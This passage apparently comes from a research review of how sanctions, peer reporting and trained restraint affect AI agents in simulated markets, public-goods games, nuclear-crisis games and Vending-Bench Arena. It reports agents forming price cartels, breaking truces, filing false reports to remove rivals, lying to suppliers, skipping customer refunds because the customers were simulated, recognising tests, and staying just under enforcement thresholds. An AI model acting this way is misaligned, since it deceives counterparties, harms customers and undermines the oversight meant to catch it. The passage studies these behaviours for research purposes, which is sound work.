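| 47 cheap, 27 expensive (competitive) | $63.30 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 cheap, 0 expensive | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
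| 80 cheap, 5 expensive | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |

The third row counts as severe collusion, yet customers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than in the competitive equilibrium. The agents have specialised, but they produce so much that neither gains from it.

The profit figures suggest that something similar happened in many of the runs without a rule. In those runs, the two firms together earned $79,829 on average. The runs lasted at least 25 rounds, since one of the published notices comes from round 25. At the competitive equilibrium, the firms would earn about $72,000 in 25 rounds and $87,000 in 30, so their average profit was at most 11% above the competitive level, and below it if the runs lasted 28 rounds or more. The study also reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 without a rule and 22.1 under sanctions, but these values appear to compare the profit of a whole run with the competitive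 profit of a single round, so they don't show how far the firms exceeded the competitive level.

Under sanctions, total profit fell by $13,014 a run. Lower prices could explain part of the fall, but the fines could account for about half of it. If each of the 427 fines took a full round's competitive profit of $1,444, they would total about $6,850 a run. Higher production costs may also have contributed. If each firm followed the advice to diversify and made about 37 units of each product, prices would match the competitive equilibrium, but each firm would earn $1,344 a round instead of $1,444 because it would make more of what costs it more to produce.

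A known threshold also gives firms a target. A firm can recover its standing only if concentration is 0.65 or lower, which still allows one firm to sell 77% of a product. Average concentration under sanctions works out at about 0.63, just under the limit. An average can't show whether firms deliberately aimed for the limit, as taxpayers do at a threshold, but the researchers could check the records of individual runs. They acknowledge that agents may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing.

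### Telling a model about a sanction

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *GT-HARMBENCH* that text in a prompt can change how agents play, even though the written ban failed. They wrote 1,535 stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether a defence minister should accept limits on autonomous weapons, and gave each one the structure of a simple two-player game. Two copies of the same model played each game, one for each side. Across 15 models, the two copies' choices gave the highest possible total payoff in 61% of the stories.

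They then tried five interventions on six of the models. Each consists of a short addition to the story about some arrangement that favours the cooperative action:

- The other side has sent a message that it will take that action.
- The other side has signed a binding contract to take it.
- A trusted mediator recommends it.
- The player will pay a penalty for doing anything else.
- The player will receive a payment for doing it.

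All five raised the success rate on average, from 3 percentage points for the contract to 31 for the mediator. But no one collected a penalty or made a payment, and each model chose only once per story, so the experiment tests only how models respond to a described sanction. The mediator recommends the action that the benchmark counts as correct, so a model can score well by simply following its advice, which would explain the mediator's large effect.

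Two of the interventions backfired in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. Without an intervention, the pairs crashed in 6% of these stories. Crashes rose to 26% when Cobben and colleagues told each player that the other had promised to swerve, and to 38% when they described the promise as a binding contract.

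Going straight is the best response to a driver who will certainly swerve, so the models reasoned correctly from what they had read. But both players read it, and neither was bound to swerve. A contract that forced both to swerve would prevent every crash. In a group of agents, announcing a commitment that nobody enforces can therefore be worse than announcing nothing.

How closely a model follows its payoffs also depends on how they are presented. In the stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, both copies of a model defected 32% of the time on average. When the researchers showed only the table of payoffs, that rose to 91%. Claude 4.5 Opus changed the most. Its two copies cooperated in 98% of the stories and in almost none of the bare tables.

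This makes it harder to apply the deterrence condition to language models. An agent that reads a story about patients or soldiers may cooperate even when the payoffs favour defection, so a sanction that the condition calls for may be unnecessary. The same agent may maximise its payoff, as the condition assumes, once it sees a row of dollar amounts. The firms in the simulated market saw their profits and costs as numbers in every round, which may be one reason the written ban had so little effect. To find out whether a penalty will work, a designer should test it with the prompts and data that the agents will see in use.

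### Agents that pay to punish each other

In the simulated market, a program imposed the sanctions, so no agent had to decide whether punishing a violator was worth the burden. Many groups have no such program, and their members have to enforce the rules themselves. This creates a second dilemma, since everyone benefits when a violator stops, but only the member who punishes the violator bears the burden.

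Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested enforcement with groups of seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and share it equally among the members, whatever each one contributed. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish each other and one whose members can't. A member can spend one token to reward another member with one token or to punish them by taking three away.

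If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 through its share of the pool, so it saves 15.4 by contributing nothing. If the other six members each spend one token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and ends up worse off than if it had contributed. If only five do so, it loses 15, which is slightly too little to make contributing the better choice. Each member has an incentive to leave the punishment to the others, but in this example all six have to take part unless someone spends more than one token.

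The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The share of people in the group with sanctions is from the final rounds.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share in the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
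| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did, but it almost never punished anyone. GPT-4o also relied on rewards. These results don't show that the threat of punishment kept contributions up, because the agents may have been inclined to contribute anyway. Running the same models without sanctions would help separate the two explanations.

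The models that reason at length before answering generally did worse. In the o1-mini groups, agents contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of decisions, and most stayed out of the group with sanctions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation. All of these models are old by now, and their training differed in ways other than reasoning, so the result may not hold for current systems.

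The last row of the table shows that agents can lose more from peer enforcement than they gain from contributing. Contributions of 12.6 tokens should have given each agent a payoff of about 47.5, compared with 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone, but the average was 37. Each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, one from the punisher and three from its target, so the missing 10.5 tokens correspond to about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent per round.

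### False reports

Peer enforcement gets worse when members gain from punishing the innocent. Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations for *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), in which agents compete and can report each other for breaking the rules. In one, marketing agents write social media posts and compete for votes; in another, chatbots compete for users' approval; and in the third, fishing companies share a lake. The rules come from real policies, such as advertising standards and a code of conduct for fisheries.

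Half of the agents in each simulation are good and half are bad. Ye and Steinhardt instructed some of the bad agents to compete aggressively or to misuse the reporting system. They gave the others no such instructions, but had trained them on examples of bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with marketing or fishing. Earlier research had found that this kind of narrow training can make a model behave badly in general.

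The simplest enforcement mechanism removes any agent that someone reports. Under it, the bad agents broke more rules and filed false reports against competitors. As a result, the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations.

The bad agents have an incentive to report even competitors that broke no rule. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes evenly, each gets 4. Removing one raises the average for the rest to 4.27, and an agent loses nothing by filing a report. A rival therefore gains from every conviction, unlike the inspector in the inspection game.

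In the fishing simulation, by contrast, even a selfish agent does best by reporting the real offenders, because a company that takes too many fish leaves fewer for everyone. The specially trained agents mostly filed accurate reports, and the simple mechanism removed bad agents faster than good ones. Ye and Steinhardt take this as evidence that the false reports elsewhere were strategic. Some of the bad agents' written reasoning also mentioned using reports to eliminate competitors. But agents instructed to compete aggressively filed many false reports even in this simulation, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

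### Scoring the reporters

One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because a large one would be too expensive to run on every report. The checks helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. But an agent whose report fails the check can file another in the next round without penalty.

The mechanism could remove any agent that files a false report. This deters abuse, but it also removes good agents when they make an honest mistake or when the checker wrongly rejects their accurate report. In the chatbot simulation with the specially trained agents, this rule did worse than removing agents at random.

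Ye and Steinhardt's alternative is to give each agent a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that passed the check and f is the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. When agents report someone, the mechanism adds up their reliability scores and checks the accused only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with one false report has a score of 0.5 and needs support from someone else. A false report never removes the agent that filed it. It only makes that agent's later reports count for less.

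In this version, an agent can protect its score by mixing accurate reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt prevent this by making each false report count for more than the last. They replace f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so with k = 3 the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows the score of an agent whose reports are half accurate and half false.

| Reports so far | Every report counts equally | False reports count triple | Penalty also escalates |
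|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Without escalation, the score settles at a level that lets a few such agents together trigger checks indefinitely. With escalation, the score keeps falling, and their reports eventually have no effect. Escalation also penalizes honest agents that make mistakes. With k = 3, an agent needs six accurate reports after one mistake before it can trigger a check alone again, and 18 after two mistakes.

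The next table shows how well each mechanism separated good agents from the specially trained bad ones. A value of 1 means the mechanism did no better than random removal. A value of 2 means it removed roughly twice the share of bad agents that random removal would, for the same share of good agents removed.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
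| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with escalation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt report that their best mechanism wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simplest one at the same rate of correct removals. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of them it also used less compute for checks than checking every report.

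The escalating score wasn't always the best choice. When bad agents were explicitly instructed to misuse reports, removing false reporters worked better in all three simulations, because those agents filed so many false reports that they were quickly removed. When the instructions only called for aggressive competition, plain checking did best in the marketing and chatbot simulations. A designer who knows what kind of abuse to expect can use a more specialised mechanism, but otherwise the escalating score is safer.

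These results measure which agents the mechanism removes, so they provide little evidence about deterrence. An agent that broke fewer rules to avoid removal would not be counted as a success. The simulations also assume that the bad agents don't try to fool the checker. A small language model is probably easy to mislead, and an agent that learned how could get its false reports accepted and so raise its reliability score.

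### The cost of each measure to the group

An enforcement system can also do harm by making ordinary cooperation too burdensome. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) measures this harm for several kinds of guardrail. Its simulation scores each interaction between two agents by the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial.

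A graded score keeps information that a pass/fail test loses. Suppose an agent has 100 interactions, each with a 60% chance of being beneficial. A test that passes anything above 50% accepts all of them and records no problem, while the graded scores add up to 40 expected harmful interactions. In a companion test, one simulated agent cut its costs by 98% while its work got steadily worse. It kept passing the pass/fail tests, but the graded scores showed the decline.

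The table gives the average effect of changing one measure while keeping the rest of the simulation the same. Welfare is the agents' total payoff, and the harm rate is the average probability that an accepted interaction is harmful.

| Measure | Change | Welfare | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on each interaction | 0% to 30% | 136 to 72 | 0.294 to 0.313 |
| Random audits | 0% to 50% of interactions | 112 to 107 | 0.299 to 0.300 |
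| Loss of reputation over time | 0% to 30% per period | 118 to 108 | 0.292 to 0.303 |
| Harm rate at which the system freezes an agent | 0.65 to 0.35 | 147 to 109 | 0.327 to 0.300 |
| Harm rate at which the system freezes an agent | 0.35 to 0.20 | 109 to 38 | 0.300 to 0.335 |
| Charge for expected harm, paid by each agent | 0% to 100% | 262 to −68 | 0.315 to 0.315 |

Lowering the freezing threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 was the only change in the table that made interactions safer. It cut the harm rate by about 8%, but it also cut welfare by 26%. Lowering the threshold further to 0.20 made both worse, probably because an ordinary interaction already has a harm rate of about 0.3, so such a strict limit also freezes agents that do no unusual harm.

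Aiersilan and Savitt emphasise another comparison, in which strict rules reduced welfare by 40% without lowering the harm rate. But compared with the scenario without rules, the strict scenario also had different payoffs and more opportunistic and hostile agents. The rules may have prevented additional harm from the extra hostile agents. The freezing comparison is a fairer test because it keeps the agents and payoffs the same.

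Welfare falls sharply in the table as the charge for harm rises, partly because of how Aiersilan and Savitt count welfare. At a charge of zero, the total of 262 leaves out the harm. At 50%, the charges on the two agents in an interaction add up to exactly the expected harm, and welfare is 97. If the harm is real and falls on others, 97 is closer than 262 to the true value of these interactions at every level of the charge. At 100%, each agent is charged for all of the harm, so the calculation counts it twice.

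The charge also could not change the agents' behaviour, because most of them follow fixed scripts in these runs and carry on as before once they have paid it. In a companion simulation, the system adjusted its standard for accepting interactions while charging agents for harm. The harm rate fell by 34%, and welfare regained much of what it had lost because of the charge.

Aiersilan and Savitt also included agents scripted to stay just below the level at which the system would freeze them. This group had the highest welfare of any scenario (355) and a harm rate of 0.353. Because the behaviour was scripted, the experiment does not show whether language models would find the strategy themselves.

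The companion tests with language models were small. In a market with dishonest agents, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 offers. A system that counted only harmful trades would rate that market as very safe, even though hardly any trading took place.

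## Whether restraint survives competition, and what it costs

A written ban had almost no effect on the firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market. Sanctions did have an effect, but a program had to impose them. Many AI agents will work where no such program exists, and their behavior there depends largely on their training. A company that deploys a restrained agent will want to know how much it could lose to rivals whose agents are less restrained.

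### How strategically current models play

An agent may refrain from cheating because it has learned not to, or because it plays too badly to see what cheating would gain. In the second case, the restraint may disappear once the model improves. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems cooperate, raises this worry about experiments with the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Citing a 2024 study by Hua and colleagues, it describes current models as not very strategic or goal-oriented, so their cooperation could give false reassurance. It adds that models react strongly to how a game is worded, that they have probably read about the famous games in training, and that they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

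The claim that models are weak strategists no longer looks right for the leading models of 2026. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which each model announced a move every turn and then chose its actual move, which could differ. Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but didn't adjust to it. In a simulated market later that year, another model persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and then undercut them by one cent.

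The models also misjudged each other. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude interpreted this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated much further than Claude had forecast, and won.

The Foundation's other doubts have held up better. GPT-5.2 played very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline, and several models in the simulated market wrote that they knew they were in a simulation.

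### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne's third model was Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only a description in words. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and told only the player whose action had been replaced.

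Twelve games had a deadline and nine didn't. GPT-5.2 behaved like two different players:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% of games | 100% of games |

A value of 175 stands for nuclear posturing, and 900 lies between a threat to launch a strategic strike (850) and a final warning (950). GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 (all-out nuclear war) twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lower choice, once from 950 and once from 725.

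The experiment can't establish that training made GPT-5.2 restrained and that the deadline removed that restraint, partly because the games differed in more than the deadline. Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about the survival of a regime, so the stakes differed too. He acknowledges this but argues that each model's style was consistent enough across scenarios to make the deadline the likelier cause.

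GPT-5.2 also faced different opponents in the two settings. Three of its four open-ended games were against Claude, which won all six of its open-ended games against other models. Five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, the weakest player overall. The difference in opponents can't fully explain GPT-5.2's better results with deadlines, because its record against Claude alone went from 0–3 without a deadline to 3–0 with one.

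The table also covers only 12 games, of which GPT-5.2 won six. If chance alone had decided which six, GPT-5.2 would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time. A real difference between the conditions is therefore likely, but this result doesn't show what caused it.

Even if the deadline was the cause, GPT-5.2's restraint in the other games may not have come from training. The model tended to forecast that opponents would be less aggressive than they were, and a player who expects a mild move has less reason to escalate. A deadline also changes what a strategic player should do. The threat of later retaliation can deter escalation, but nobody can retaliate after the last turn. Isolating the effect of training would require running the same scenarios with and without a deadline, using versions of one model with and without the training.

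Claude held to a different limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and threatened a strategic strike in 64%, but it never chose all-out war, with or without a deadline. Payne thinks the model learned this limit, but the evidence is thin because all-out war was rare for every model. Gemini chose it deliberately once in 14 games (counting its game against itself twice, once for each side). A model that chose all-out war at that rate would have a 35% chance of never choosing it in 14 games.

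Eight of the 30 available actions gave something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The furthest the models went in reducing the violence was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7% of moves. A developer who had only watched GPT-5.2 play without a deadline might have thought it safe, so Payne recommends testing models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios.

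### Vending machines in competition

The simulated market comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each is scored on its own bank balance.

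In the published prompt for the single-player version, the model's primary goal is to maximize profits, and only the final balance counts. The results therefore show how models behave for an owner who demands profit. Models may behave better for an owner who also asks for honest dealing.

Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena in early 2026 and congratulated itself when bottled water reached $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Later runs produced a mixture of results:

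| Run in 2026 | Result | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 took part, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 proposed every agreement, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
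| September | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 | None |

The May and June results are from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the September results are from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The July balances are less certain because they come from a summary of a press report by the Japanese site TechFeed.

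Inc. Russia describes how one of the July agreements collapsed. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded a penalty for Opus.

A simple calculation shows why these agreements were fragile. Suppose three machines together sell 90 bottles a day, and customers buy from the cheapest, as they almost always do in the Arena. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. A seller that charges $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others only match its price, each seller then makes $19.20 a day. The seller that cut its price first loses just 30 cents a day compared with the agreed price, so it stays ahead for 127 days. But two days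 of a price war with no profit for anyone would cost it $39, more than it gained.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the six games, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 once identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later made similar proposals.

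The management that received Sol's complaint accepted reports but never acted on them. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of a sanction was zero, so no penalty could have deterred an agent that realised this. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, it usually seemed to fear the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. An agent that behaves well because it expects punishment may stop when it learns that nobody is enforcing the rules.

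Fable 5 went ahead even though it had called price-fixing unethical and illegal earlier in the same run. It suggested that a price agreement could pass as "market stabilization". In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8.

Some of this may have happened because the models knew the market wasn't real. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard Vending-Bench as a source of observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models' trustworthiness.

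### Whether better conduct lowers earnings

Opus 5 earned its average balance of $11,182 in the single-player test, where it had no competitors to collude with. In the Arena, it finished slightly behind Sol. Some reports of the July run nevertheless suggest that misconduct is profitable. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the competition and gives Opus 5's $11,182 as the highest average balance.

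Andon Labs found none of the deception in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but most of its losses came from bad business decisions, not from a refusal to lie or cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, although some trained trust in other people might have made it easier to defraud. It also accepted prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and refused to lower the price of a Coke when customers had stopped buying. It did much better with a lower reasoning setting, perhaps because it then filled its memory less often.

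GPT-5.5's results, by contrast, suggest that restraint can survive competition. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he isn't a neutral witness. But Andon Labs describes earlier GPT models as its example of success without misconduct, and says that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were true.

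GPT-5.5 won in the Arena, but in the single-player test it averaged $7,524 to Opus 4.7's $10,937. Better general business management therefore doesn't explain GPT-5.5's win. Something about competition helped it or hurt Opus 4.7.

More recent single-player results also show no simple link between conduct and money. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, averaged $14,428. Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. Opus 5.5's refusal to join cartels can't explain that drop, because single-player runs have no other players to form a cartel with.

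These models differ in skill as well as conduct, so comparing them can't show what restraint costs. A better test would run one model in the same games with and without an instruction to deal honestly. The experimenters would have to check that the instruction changed the model's conduct, then compare the balances.

### Refusing to collude and refusing to lie

The vending market suggests one reason a well-behaved model can win. Suppose two of the three sellers agree to charge $2.15 and the third refuses to join them. As long as the cartel lasts, the third can charge $2.14, sell all 90 bottles and make $57.60 a day, more than either of the others, without breaking a promise to anyone.

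Refusing to join a cartel costs an owner money only if the cartel would otherwise have held. If one refusal leads to open competition and the price falls to $1.60, each machine makes $3 a day instead of $19.50. The three owners together lose $49.50 a day, a third of which falls on the owner of the restrained agent. Customers gain the same $49.50 because they pay 55 cents less for each of the 90 bottles. But if truces break as often as they did in July, an owner would be unwise to count on full cartel profits.

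Opus 5.5 shows that training can produce a firm refusal of this kind. In its four Arena games, it considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. None of the models in those games colluded, and together they still earned more than the three models in July, though they were also newer.

Opus 5.5's restraint didn't extend to suppliers. In one single-player run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda that actually cost it $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.8 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Opus 5 had also invented quotes, so the lying wasn't a new substitute for collusion. Supporters of trained restraint hope that a model will apply what it learns to actions nobody listed, but Opus 5.5, which refused to fix prices, still lied to suppliers.

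An agent that refuses to lie can lose to one that lies. If the liar buys sodas at $1.00 and its honest rival pays $1.35, the liar can charge $1.34 and take every customer. The honest agent can't match that price without a loss, and the supplier loses 35 cents on each can it sells to the liar. The honest agent can still compete if it finds a cheaper supplier or bargains better, which may be how GPT-6 Astra earned the most.

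### A limit that helps the player who accepts it

Accepting a limit alone can also be an advantage, for instance in the game of Chicken. The table gives one driver's payoff:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −1 |
| Go straight | 1 | −10 |

If the drivers can't coordinate and both play the same way, each goes straight 10% of the time in equilibrium. They crash once in a hundred games, and each gets −0.1 on average.

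If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other can see it, she can no longer swerve. The other driver must then choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so he swerves and she gets 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is easier to believe when a player has limited its own future options. His 1960 work on the strategy of conflict is one of the foundations of Payne's simulation.

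The driver gains from throwing out her wheel only if the other driver sees that she has done it. If he doesn't, he still goes straight 10% of the time, and her average stays at −0.1. She also loses badly if he has thrown out his own wheel, so committing helps her only if the chance of that is below 10%.

A spending limit can work the same way. Suppose an agent is shopping for a machine worth $300 to the buyer it represents, the seller would accept anything above $150, and they would normally agree on $225. If the seller can see that the agent's card holds only $200, selling at $200 is better for the seller than not selling, and the buyer saves $25. But if the seller needed at least $220, the limit would prevent a sale both sides wanted. A soft cap is weaker in bargaining, because the seller can wait for the agent to ask the buyer for more.

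Whether a commitment helps depends on which option it removes. A car that visibly can't go straight at an oncoming driver signals that it will swerve. The other driver then goes straight every time and gets 1, while the restrained driver gets −1 instead of −0.1. Their combined payoff rises slightly and bystanders no longer have to fear a crash, but the restrained car's owner bears the loss for safety that mostly benefits others.

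GPT-5.2 seems to have been in that position when it played without a deadline. Its opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than for either of the other models. But they had learned to expect it to hold back, so they escalated. In some scenarios, it lost despite having the larger nuclear arsenal. Payne counts a victory with nuclear weapons like any other, so his win rates reflect the games GPT-5.2 lost through restraint but not the harm its restraint spared the simulated populations.

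When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns, while a game between two copies of Claude ended in a knockout on turn 7. These are single games, but they are what one would expect if restraint is a disadvantage mainly against a rival that lacks it.

### When rivals exploit restraint

In the prisoner's dilemma, as with the fishing fleets, a player who accepts a limit when others don't ends up worse off. But when players meet repeatedly, a player can hold back and still respond to what the others do.

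Suppose two players each get 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows the total over ten rounds for three ways of playing. A copycat cooperates in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

| | Against a copycat | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Copycat | 30 | 9 |
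| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Cooperating unconditionally with a constant defector costs 10 points compared with defecting too. The copycat loses just one, in the first round.

The best approach depends on the mix of rivals. If 80% of a player's rivals always defect and the rest are copycats, a player who always cooperates averages 6, one who always defects averages 10.8, and a copycat averages 13.2. A copycat outscores a player who always defects until about 94% of rivals are defectors, while a player who always cooperates does so only until about 62% are.

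In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in tournaments that imitated evolution, recording nearly 32,000 decisions. Payne reports that OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was catastrophic for them among hostile players, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected, and Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. The models also wrote about how long a game was likely to last and what strategy the other player was using.

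The tournaments support the calculation, since the models that kept cooperating did badly when many of their rivals did not. The models are old, though, and all of them had presumably been trained on text about the prisoner's dilemma and the strategy of copying the other player's last move. An agent that handles this game well may not recognise the same problem in a negotiation over soda.

Developers could try to train models to show restraint only if their rivals do, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that each agent accept a law only if all the others accept it. But a strategy of copying rivals is meant to retaliate against the player who cheated, and much of the misconduct in the vending market hurts someone else. An agent that lied to suppliers because its competitors did would be punishing the suppliers. It could instead refuse to trade with a dishonest competitor or report it,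 but reporting is useless if nobody acts on the report, as in the Arena.
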